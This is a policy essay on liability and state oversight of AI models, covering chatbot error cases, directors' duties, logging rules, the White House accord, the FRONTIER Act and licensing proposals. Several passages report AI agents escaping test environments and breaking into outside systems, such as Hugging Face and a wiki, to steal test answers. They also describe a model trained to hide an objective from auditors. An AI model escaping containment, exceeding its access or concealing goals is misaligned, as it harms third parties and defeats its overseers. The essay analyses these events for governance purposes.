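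If 100 errors cost £1,000 each, the first deployer's omission adds £40,000 to the losses, but the deployer pays nothing. The second deployer's omission adds £60,000, and that deployer pays £100,000. A firm with poor reviewers therefore has a defence that a firm with good ones lacks. Courts could avoid this by awarding a share of the loss equal to the claimant's lost chance of avoiding it, as some American courts do when a late diagnosis reduces a patient's chance of survival. They could also ask whether the reviewers should have been better. Either way, the judge needs a detection rate for that kind of error.

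### A tool, an agent or a product

The simplest theory treats the model as a tool, so its output is the deployer's own act. The *Moffatt* adjudicator took roughly this view. Under this theory, the customer has one obvious defendant, and the company can't escape liability by blaming its software.

Reed and colleagues point out that a user's responsibility for a tool depends on which failures the user could foresee and what precautions the user took. Holding the deployer responsible for a fault that arose in training makes it pay for something it couldn't control, but excusing it leaves the victim uncompensated unless the law also reaches the developer. Reed and colleagues would keep the deployer primarily responsible, but divide responsibility along the supply chain according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm.

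Ayres and Balkin (2024), two Yale law professors, prefer to compare the model to an agent in the legal sense, someone who acts on behalf of a principal. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, they argue that many legal rules depend on what a person intended, but a model has no intentions in the human sense, so a company could escape those rules by having a model do the work. They propose judging AI by objective standards instead. The law would either presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions or compare its behaviour with what reasonable care requires. In both cases, a human or a company would be liable.

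This makes a deployer responsible both for what the model does on its behalf, as an employer is responsible for an employee's wrongs at work, and for its own failure to train or supervise the model properly. Replacing a person with a program should not lower the duty of care. If a financial adviser owes clients the highest standard of care, so does a firm that gives the same advice through a model.

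Contract law already works partly like this. Ayres and Balkin cite a Connecticut statute under which electronic agents can make a binding contract even if no human knew of it. Reed and colleagues mention a United Nations model law that makes the user of an automated contracting system responsible for its transactions unless the other party knew, or should have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. If a customer talked a car dealer's chatbot into selling a car for one dollar, the dealer would therefore probably not be bound by the sale.

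The hardest problem for the agency theory is how to judge a single wrong answer. An employer is normally liable for an employee's carelessness, not for every mistake, and a model can't be careless in the ordinary sense. Suppose clerks give 20 wrong answers in 1,000, three of them through carelessness. A model gives ten, but six are mistakes that no careful clerk would make. If a judge compares each answer with a careful clerk's, the firm pays for three errors with the clerks and six with the model, although half as many customers get wrong answers from the model. The firm can perhaps pay the extra compensation out of what it saves on wages. But if the judge excuses the firm because the model is better overall, six customers bear losses that they could have recovered from the firm if a clerk had made the same mistakes.

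Ayres and Balkin also argue that rules about intention mainly protect human freedom. American law makes it hard for public figures to sue for defamation because people might otherwise be afraid to speak. A program has no such fear, but the company that runs it may. A developer facing negligence claims could train its model to avoid true criticism of litigious politicians, and its users would lose information they have a right to receive. Ayres and Balkin reply that a listener's right to information doesn't justify applying a test of intention to a program that has no intentions. This explains why the test suits programs badly, but it doesn't prevent users from losing that information.

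*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) takes the comparison further without treating AI as a legal person. It proposes factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, and applies them to wrongful-death claims against a chatbot company.

For developers, Ayres and Balkin draw on product liability. They compare a model that defames people to a defectively designed product, not to a careless journalist, because it generates text on request and doesn't investigate anything. Its designers should choose training material carefully, filter harmful output, test the model and keep updating it. A warning to users wouldn't excuse a poor design. When several companies contribute to a model, each company's duty would depend on its role.

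The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise after sale while it still controls the product, for example through updates. The manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, although member states may restrict that defence.

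The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover money lost through bad information or discrimination, so neither Moffatt nor the Dutch benefit claimants could have used it.

The biggest uncertainty about the product theory is whether a false sentence is a defect. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper's health tip that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader was injured, but the court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's recitals likewise exclude information from the definition of a product. In Florida, according to Moen, the *Garcia* judge similarly accepted that the app was a product where the claims arose from defects in the app, such as missing age checks,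 but not where they arose from "ideas or expressions within the app".

A chatbot that recommends a fatal dose of a drug is hard to classify as either a faulty machine or a newspaper. It is probably closer to a faulty machine, because its training and software produce the dangerous advice and may produce it again for the next patient. But a court still has to decide how safe people are entitled to expect a model to be when every model makes some mistakes. Ayres and Balkin would weigh a design's risks against its usefulness, which would require the judge to consider much of the same evidence as in a negligence case.

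Courts can apply different theories of liability to deployers and developers. It makes sense to treat a chatbot's statements as the deployer's own, since the customer has dealt with nobody else, and to judge the developer by how it designed and tested the model. The deployer could then try to recover what it paid the customer from the developer, though the contract between them may prevent that.

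### What a company's directors owe

Shareholders sometimes sue directors personally for failing to oversee a company. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, these suits rely on *Caremark*, a 1996 decision that directors must try in good faith to set up an adequate system for informing the board about legal risks. The American Bar Association's Business Law Today quotes the test that Delaware's supreme court adopted in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006, under which directors are liable only if they "utterly failed" to implement any reporting system or controls, or had a system and "consciously failed" to monitor it.

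This standard is much lower than reasonable care. Suppose a bank's directors receive a quarterly report on its chatbot's errors, discuss it and unwisely decide to delay hiring new reviewers for a year. A customer may be able to show that the bank was negligent, but the directors would probably not be liable, because they had a reporting system and paid attention to it. They would be more likely to be liable if they had never asked for any report, or had ignored clear warnings that the chatbot was breaking the law.

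The standard is low partly because directors could otherwise owe far more than they earn for a mistake that looks obvious only in hindsight. The *Caremark* judge also thought that making liability hard to prove would help companies recruit good directors. In addition, Delaware lets companies exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies do, so a shareholder seeking damages from those directors has to prove bad faith.

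Later cases made the duty somewhat stricter. In 2021 a Delaware court let a claim proceed against Boeing's directors because safety was "mission-critical" for an aircraft company. A 2023 decision about McDonald's extended the duty to executives within their own areas of responsibility. A court could reasonably see model safety as equally central to a frontier developer. Business Law Today recommends that every listed company put AI experts on its board, which goes beyond what these cases require. That may be good advice, but a board has not "utterly failed" in its duty just because it lacks an AI expert.

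A finding that an institution's directors met the *Caremark* standard is very weak evidence that its reviewers caught errors or that anyone fixed them.

### Why a firm may prefer not to look

The Tumbler Ridge allegations illustrate the incentive against monitoring that Reed and colleagues describe. OpenAI staff reportedly reviewed chats and recommended calling the police, so the plaintiffs can argue that the company knew of the danger. If OpenAI had never reviewed users' chats, they would have to argue that it should have done so.

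Claimants in negligence don't always need to prove that a firm knew about a problem, since they can argue that a careful firm would have discovered it. But that argument takes expert evidence about what other firms do, whereas one sentence in an internal email may be enough to prove that the firm knew. Such an email can also support punitive damages, which some courts award against defendants who consciously ignored a danger.

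Regulation can strengthen a firm's incentive not to look for faults. Reed and colleagues give the example of a financial firm whose monitoring, required by one regulator, reveals bias in a model. The finding could expose the firm to action under financial rules, data protection law and the EU's AI Act at the same time. A firm least wants to learn of a fault when it is too late to prevent the harm but early enough to establish responsibility. Monitoring is still in the firm's interest if it lets the firm stop a fault before many people suffer, so the temptation not to look is greatest where errors harm people who seldom complain.

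### Rules that reward looking

Legislators can require logs, but the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping them applies only to high-risk systems, which most customer-service chatbots are not. Six months is also short compared with the time people have to sue, which under the new product directive is generally three years from when the claimant learns of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. A deployer could therefore delete its logs lawfully and then be unable to explain what happened. Keeping everything for years puts privacy at risk, because people tell chatbots private things. On 3 December 2026 a federal judge in California ordered the release of most of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats, over OpenAI's objections, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). A sensible rule would require longer storage with restricted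 access for conversations that led to a complaint or a consequential decision, and allow earlier deletion of the rest.

Regulators can treat a firm more leniently if it reports its own failure. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office promises to take self-reporting into account when it decides how to respond. This helps with fines but not with private lawsuits, since the report may give customers the evidence they need to sue. In American federal courts, claimants generally can't use a later repair to prove that the defendant was negligent beforehand. That rule would have covered Air Canada's promise to update its chatbot if the case had been heard there, but probably not its employee's admission that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

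A safe harbour goes further and protects a firm from some liability if it meets stated conditions. The Exchange Act's defence for brokers with reasonable procedures is one example. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses a defence to certain data-breach claims if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, protects a defendant that discovers its own violation through testing, including deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave, which gives firms a reason to look for violations instead of a reason not to.

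Safe harbours may leave victims to pay for their own injuries. If a hospital follows an approved framework and its model still injures a patient, a full defence means the hospital owes the patient nothing. Firms may also buy a certificate and do nothing more. A better safe harbour would reduce fines and punitive damages but leave ordinary compensation unchanged. It would also require the firm to measure how many errors its reviewers catch and to fix any problems it finds.

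The last remedy is to hold missing records against whoever should have kept them. The *Moffatt* adjudicator did this on a small point. Air Canada was best placed to show what the bereavement fare would have been but offered no evidence, so the adjudicator assumed that the evidence wouldn't have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure. Lawyers call this an adverse inference. Under the EU's new directive, a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence and presume that the product was defective if the defendant refuses.

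Both rules work best when the evidence exists. The directive's disclosure duty covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a company that never kept a log has none to disclose. If the case is too technically complex to prove, the claimant may benefit from another presumption, but must first show that a defect or its link to the damage is likely. American federal courts are stricter with claimants. A judge can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party had a duty to preserve them for litigation and meant to deprive its opponent of them. This instruction is usually unavailable against a firm that never kept logs.

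A legislature could close the gap by listing the records that deployers must keep and presuming, unless the deployer proves otherwise, that a missing record would have supported the customer. Small businesses would object to the cost, but the companies that sell chatbots could include suitable logging as standard. The presumption should cover only what the record would have contained. A missing conversation log would help a customer prove what the chatbot told her, but not how much she lost.

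### One wrong answer, with records and without

Suppose an insurer runs a chatbot, built on Heron, that answers questions about home insurance. On 10 May a customer tells the chatbot that her house will stand empty for six weeks and asks whether she needs extra cover. The chatbot tells her her policy covers an empty house for 60 days, but the real limit is 30. On the 38th day a pipe bursts, and repairs cost $9,060. The insurer rejects her claim. An extension would have cost $60, so the wrong answer has cost her $9,000.

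In the first version, the insurer has good records. Its log contains the whole conversation, the version of Heron and the documents the chatbot searched. The 60-day limit came from an old policy booklet that somebody reloaded by mistake on 3 May. The insurer asks the chatbot 200 test questions after every update, including that one, but none concerned empty houses. Staff removed the booklet on 21 May, after another customer queried the limit.

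The judge can now find that the insurer owed its customer a duty of care. The insurer could foresee that a chatbot would sometimes misstate a policy, even if nobody foresaw this mistake. Testing was a sensible precaution, but the insurer could also have spent a few minutes comparing the loaded documents with its list of current policies. That check would have found the old booklet, so skipping it caused the loss, and the customer wins $9,000.

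So the insurer loses here despite its good records. The records do show a regulator that the insurer had a working system with one gap, and the insurer can use them to search for everyone else who got the same answer between 3 and 21 May and warn them before their pipes burst. If the log had shown that the customer asked about a different policy, one that does allow 60 days, the insurer would have won. If it had shown that staff knew about the booklet on 4 May and left it in place, the insurer would be in much worse trouble than a firm that kept no log.

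In the second version, the insurer keeps no records. The customer has a screenshot of the answer, and the insurer can say only that its chatbot normally gives the right limit. She probably wins $9,000 again, as Moffatt won with a screenshot. But nobody can find out why the chatbot said 60 days or who else relied on that answer. A customer without a screenshot has only her own account of what the chatbot told her, and may well lose.

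The difference matters more across many customers. Suppose that in one year wrong answers cost 15 customers $9,000 each, and only five of them have screenshots. Another five customers honestly misremember what the chatbot told them and also claim $9,000 each. Assume that if the insurer has logs, the court sees them and decides every case correctly.

| | Successful claims | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|
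| Logs kept | 15 genuine | $135,000 |
| No logs; customers must prove what the chatbot told them | 5 genuine | $45,000 |
| No logs; court presumes that the customers are right | 15 genuine, 5 mistaken | $180,000 |

Without a presumption, keeping logs costs the insurer an extra $90,000 in compensation. With one, keeping logs saves it $45,000, because it can use them to defeat the five mistaken claims. The insurer would then have a financial reason to keep logs, as long as storing and searching them cost less than $45,000. But the presumption also makes an insurer without logs pay $45,000 to people it never misled. A court should therefore let the insurer rebut a claim with other evidence, such as a test from the same week in which the chatbot answered the same question correctly.

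## Deciding how much the state should supervise

A judge who orders an insurer to pay $9,000 settles one customer's loss, but someone still has to decide who should supervise the company that built the model and whether the supervisor may stop it. In the United States, the proposals at the end of 2026 range from a promise signed at the White House to a power to order a model's suspension. People who agree on how dangerous AI is can still prefer different proposals because they disagree about how competent governments are.

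### Leaving companies to police themselves

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which takes its title from Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed. Microsoft and Amazon did not. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

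1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including whether it hacks into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

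Large banks arrange their risk controls in much the same way, but they also answer to a regulator. The accord has no penalties and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories and their allies disagree about its significance. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei calling it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

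The case for self-policing is that developers understand their models better than any official does, can change a control in an afternoon, and would themselves be hurt by a disaster. Companies sometimes report problems and pause work without being ordered to. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems, and OpenAI paused its most advanced training for 11 days in September.

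But three of the four layers are inside the company, and the outside auditor reports to the company's own board. OpenAI already had a security team and a board-level safety committee when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A stronger board committee might have listened, but if it hadn't, nobody outside the company could have made the executives act, and the accord doesn't give anyone outside that power.

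The promise may have slightly more legal force than Trump suggested. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public about their practices, which might include a company that announced four layers and built only two. Such a case would be hard to win, because the accord is so general that almost any internal team could count as a layer.

After the accord, Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which must report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and the federal government's responsibilities (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. It adopted its charter on 15 October, and Stan counts the 120 days from that date, which makes the deadline 12 February 2027. The task force has asked the president's science advisers for a report on topics including "model control and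 accountability". The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

### Letting an industry body write the rules

The accord also encourages the companies to meet regularly and agree on safety standards. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, expects this to grow into a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that sets and enforces rules for its members. In the Council on Foreign Relations article on the task force, Nguyen notes that Clayton once chaired the SEC and so has overseen FINRA, one such body.

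Nguyen supports the idea on conditions, because no one will trust six companies that define safety, choose the measurements and appoint the judges. The companies alone would probably measure whether AI can develop itself, how dangerous its cyber, biological and chemical abilities are, and how well they can control it. National security officials would also want to know whether a model can produce classified insights, and civil society groups would want to know whether it leaks personal information. Nguyen would therefore have a national laboratory or similar centre help decide what to measure, and let civil society groups nominate a body to speak for the public. A second class of members would include banks and hospitals that deploy frontier models. If the organisation rejected these members' advice, they could say so publicly or appeal to a government overseer.

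Nguyen attributes FINRA's legitimacy to its thousands of members and the public-interest directors on its board, but its legal backing matters at least as much. A firm that wants to sell securities to the American public generally has to join, and the SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules. Even so, a federal appeals court held in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024) that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision. A developer, by contrast, could leave a voluntary AI body and continue training models.

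An industry body with few members can still improve safety. American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, because another accident at anyone's plant might have shut them all down. Joseph Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, credits the institute with real improvements in safety but finds that it depended on having the Nuclear Regulatory Commission behind it. Utilities also mostly had local monopolies, so one that stopped to fix a reactor did not lose its customers to another. AI developers compete directly, and an agreement among them to delay their products could raise antitrust problems. An industry body looks useful for writing technical standards quickly, but it would need a statute and a public regulator before anyone could rely on it to enforce them.

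### Verifying what companies claim

California lets companies design their own precautions and gives public bodies some means of checking them. This approach is called "trust but verify", a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. Ziosi and colleagues defend it as an answer to an "evidence dilemma", in which AI changes so quickly that an early rule may lock in the wrong precaution, while a late one may leave people exposed to serious harm. California's SB 53 is meant to produce evidence in the meantime to improve later rules.

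This argument is attractive to anyone unsure how large the risks are, because information is useful whether they turn out to be large or small. Ziosi and colleagues want to go beyond the law, with better evaluation, fuller incident reports and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, has proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models.

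The main difficulty is that the state has trusted developers before verifying their claims. California requires a developer to publish its framework, but does not require any official to examine the model. Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* notes that the California report found much of the industry's transparency performative. If the published frameworks are performative too, the state will have little evidence about the models even after collecting these documents for three years.

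Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government must do the verifying first, because no independent private market for it exists, and could gradually hand it over to approved private firms. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) adds that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from scratch. Experts are scarce whether the government or private firms do the work. Of the people who wrote or advised on the Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues, one now works at Anthropic, one at OpenAI and one at the Californian office that receives incident reports.

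The passage of such laws does not show that they work. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the American states' most demanding bills failed, while modest ones that match existing industry practice became law. Companies have less reason to fight a requirement they already meet.

### A power to refuse or to halt

A developer that needs a licence must wait for permission, while one subject only to a power to halt may proceed until an official orders it to stop. Supporters of both approaches think a company shouldn't make the final decision about a risk it imposes on everyone else. Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed one that September. Their 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would bar developers from deploying an advanced model unless they took part in a testing programme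 at the Department of Energy.

A requirement to submit models for testing doesn't necessarily stop developers from releasing them untested. The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed a proposal for compulsory testing by CAISI, the federal testing centre, and found that the centre couldn't block a release. If it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. Under such a rule, if developers submitted fifteen models a year to an agency that could test only ten, the other five could be released untested. Federal testing is voluntary for now. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a framework for reviewing models before release, 17 months after Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

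The Hugging Face break-in led some members of Congress to support giving the government power to halt AI models. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes a bill that would require developers to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their most advanced models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the more detailed FRONTIER Act in July. It sorts developers into tiers, each with all the duties of the tier below.

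| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations | Report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Publish and follow a framework; annual audit; registration |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

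The financial tests cover the previous 36 months, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A start-up that raises $3 billion and sells nothing still avoids the heavier duties because it has no revenue. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that a large developer's auditor certifies that the developer complied with its framework, while a very large developer's verifier judges whether its safety practices are good enough.

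If a verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, so Heron could stay suspended for 135 days before the Secretary had to make a fresh finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and the developer can then go to court. A developer that disobeys an order faces a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day.

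The power over internal use matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were never on sale. But the Secretary may not have been able to stop them, since the bill defines catastrophic risk much as California does, and a break-in to steal test answers may not reach that level. OpenAI would at least have had to report the break-in. Under the summary's wording, loss of control counts as an incident even if nobody is hurt, which would close the gap in California's definition.

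The verifier's question is harder than the Secretary's. It must judge whether precautions are adequate to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This judgment again relies on Hand's formula, but nobody can estimate P, the probability of harm, with any confidence.

The best objection to all such powers is that the person who holds them could use them for political ends. A Secretary could threaten to suspend the model of a company that had annoyed the president, or ignore a real danger at a company the president liked. Court review and expiry dates help with the first problem. The bill does not solve the second, and makes it slightly worse by forbidding any other federal official to restrict a model on these grounds.

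Some people think even this is far too little. Team Human, a campaign described in *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), demands an international agreement to slow AI down. A treaty would address the complaint that a careful country merely falls behind a careless one, provided each government could check what the others were training.

### Relying on liability and resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), two Princeton computer scientists, dispute the premise behind most of these proposals. In *AI as Normal Technology* they compare AI to electricity, as a powerful technology that changes the economy slowly because organisations take decades to adapt. They expect people to keep control of AI by fairly ordinary means. On that view, restricting who can build models does harm because it leaves society dependent on a few companies whose failures would affect everyone.

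Narayanan and Kapoor would put defences where the damage happens. A model can't detect a fraud from a request for a friendly email about an invoice, but an email filter can check the sender and the link. They call the general aim resilience, which means that society can absorb a failure and recover. They still want governments to act, and they support incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Their position therefore has more in common with the Carnegie report than the usual division into camps suggests.

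Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is closer to a true minimalist. In *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he argues that existing agencies, courts and consumer law can deal with most harms, and that a new AI regulator would mainly slow newcomers.

Events in the summer of 2026 provide some evidence for both sides. Hugging Face's own defences ended the attack before OpenAI had told anyone about it, which is what resilience is supposed to achieve. But OpenAI's agents took over a dormant, unmonitored German wiki, and most of the world's computer systems are probably more like the wiki than Hugging Face. The agents also escaped from a company with strong reasons to contain them, which counts against the assumption that ordinary controls will be enough.

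The threat of a lawsuit gives a company too little reason to prevent losses larger than it could pay for. A company worth $50 billion that causes $500 billion of damage, for example, can pay at most a tenth of it. Liability works better for smaller losses, and it can back up other rules. The Institute for Security and Technology wants developers to remain liable for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, even under a system of federal testing.

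### Licensing the engineers

Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, would regulate the people who build AI. Sharma, a law professor, thinks that governments lack the agility and expertise to fix AI on their own and that plaintiffs seldom win against technology companies. Engineers choose the data and the tests, so Sharma would require them to hold a licence before building commercial AI products and to follow binding technical and ethical standards. Those who committed malpractice would risk losing their livelihood.

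Sharma opens with the hundreds of AI tools that developers produced for hospitals early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Some went from design to use in four weeks. Reviewers later found basic errors in how developers had trained and tested the tools, and judged none of them fit for real patients. A licensed engineer could have refused to sign off such a tool and cited a professional duty when a manager objected. The same protection might have helped whoever wrote the warnings that OpenAI's executives reportedly ignored.

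Engineering offers a discouraging precedent for licensing. Most American states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers, so the people who design cars and aircraft usually don't need a licence. The national body that sets licensing exams introduced one for software engineers in 2013 and withdrew it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Making the licence compulsory would fix the low take-up, but a profession also needs to agree on what counts as competent work. No one can yet calculate whether a model will deceive its users the way a bridge engineer can calculate a load. Hundreds of people and a good deal of AI contribute to each frontier model, so it is hard to say whose malpractice caused a failure. Sharma's proposal seems better suited to a team building a diagnostic tool for a hospital than to the training of Heron.

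### Supervising a model that speaks

Language models produce text, so an official with power over a model may also gain power over what millions of people are told about politics, history or the government. Bank supervisors, by contrast, can order a bank to hold more capital without affecting what anyone reads.

China's rules go furthest toward state supervision. Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids output that incites subversion or damages the country's image. The Measures also impose duties that few Western regulators would dispute, such as preventing discrimination and improving accuracy. Under Article 14, a provider that finds illegal content must stop producing it, correct the model (for instance by further training) and report to the authorities. Providers must pass a review before launch, so they have to build political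 judgments into the model before anyone uses it.

The effects extend beyond China when developers publish their models' weights. In September 2025 CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that they repeated misleading Communist Party narratives about four times as often as American comparison models. The result is informative, but it is also an example of a government agency judging a foreign company's models on their politics.

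China's example doesn't prove that supervision turns into censorship, because its government controlled newspapers and websites long before chatbots existed and assigned their supervision to the agency that already controlled the internet. For a democracy, the more worrying evidence comes from officials with much weaker powers. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general demanded internal records from four technology companies because their chatbots had ranked Trump poorly on antisemitism. The same month Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were "ideologically neutral". The attorney general used a power to request information, which most people consider the mildest part of supervision, and Trump used the federal purchasing budget, so neither step involved a licence or a censor.

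American courts offer some protection, though its extent is uncertain. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably couldn't make social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and misinformation. A law that made developers report how their models discuss abortion would face the same objection. A requirement to report whether a model can help make a nerve agent would be easier to defend. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's own output counts as protected speech. In 2025, the judge in the *Garcia* case declined, at an early stage of the case, to hold that it does.

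Careful drafting can remove much of the danger that officials will misuse supervision to control what models say. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already public, so an official couldn't use it against a model for explaining something found in a library. Tests of whether an agent escapes its test environment or obeys an order to stop don't depend on anyone's political views. Areas such as manipulation or advice to people in distress are more difficult because the harm lies in the words themselves. A legislature that wants supervision there should name the harm, let courts review the orders, and forbid officials to ask for changes based on a political viewpoint, even informally.

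### Disagreements about facts and about values

Part of this dispute is about numbers that people could in principle discover. Let p be the yearly chance of a severe disaster, L the loss it would cause, d the share of that expected loss that supervision would prevent, and B the yearly cost of supervision, including useful products delayed. Supervision is worth its cost if

p × d × L > B

Suppose L is $500 billion and B is $2 billion. If supervisors would prevent 40 per cent of the expected loss, supervision pays once p exceeds 1 per cent a year. If they would prevent only 5 per cent, p has to exceed 8 per cent. Two people who both put the risk at 3 per cent can therefore reach opposite conclusions because only one of them trusts the officials. Much of the argument between advocates of licensing and their critics is about d, the share of the expected loss that supervision would prevent.

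Nobody can measure p, since the disaster hasn't happened and the models keep changing. Incident reports give some idea of how often developers lose control, but not of how bad the worst case would be. Researchers can make more progress on d by planting a fault in a model and seeing who finds it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the aim, but the fourth, which could question the model but not examine its weights or training data, did not. Four teams are too few to estimate a detection rate, but governments could repeat the exercise with their own inspectors, and should do so before asking for wider powers.

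Other disagreements would remain even with perfect information. Some people think a company has no right to expose the public to even a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe without its consent. Others think an adult or a business should be free to build and use software unless someone can show that it does harm. They disagree about who should bear the burden of proof, and a better estimate of p won't settle that. People also differ over whether they fear concentrated power more in a ministry or in a company, and over how much present risk future medical benefits would justify. The evidence dilemma also involves a value judgment, since someone must choose between the two mistakes while the evidence is still coming in.

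### Congress, the states and pre-emption

American states have written most of the binding rules so far. Built In cites a count of more than 100 AI laws adopted by 38 states in the first half of 2025. Congress can pre-empt such laws, which means displacing them with a federal statute. The House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in May 2025, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't repeal a state's law by executive order, so the states kept legislating.

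Trahan and Obernolte tried again in June 2026 with the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages. It would have suspended state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call. Industry, labour and civil society groups opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The narrower FRONTIER Act replaced it. This bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. States could still regulate how people use models, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases.

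The bill's sponsors say they want to override SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law. The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte quotes a supporter who prefers uniform standards to a "fifty-state" patchwork. That is a weak argument for overriding these three laws, because they share the same thresholds and much of the same wording. State rules on hiring, therapy or lending vary far more, and the bill would not override them.

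A better argument for pre-emption is that a federal agency could see classified intelligence and order a nationwide halt, which California can't do. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive reports and help enforce the federal law. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan said of the earlier draft that this would keep the federal government from being a single point of failure. But if the Commerce Department set weak minimum standards, no state could require more. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the pre-emption clause and to the lack of any route for whistleblowers, whom SB 53 protects. A reasonable compromise would start pre-emption only once the federal rules were in force, and end it if the government stopped enforcing them.

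Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take control in January. Wilkins (2026) reports in *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation* that they are already preparing a range of AI bills. But they still disagree with one another. In June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split between those willing to compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping regulation. Trump can veto whatever they pass, and an override takes two-thirds of each house. Smith and colleagues (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to survive, though they think a federal standard and tougher oversight are possible.

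Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER and Kill Switch acts would have to reintroduce them. The new committees can subpoena documents and question executives under oath without a new statute or Trump's signature. They could demand the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment and refused to show the House of Commons. The task force's 120 days run out about six weeks after the new committees take over.
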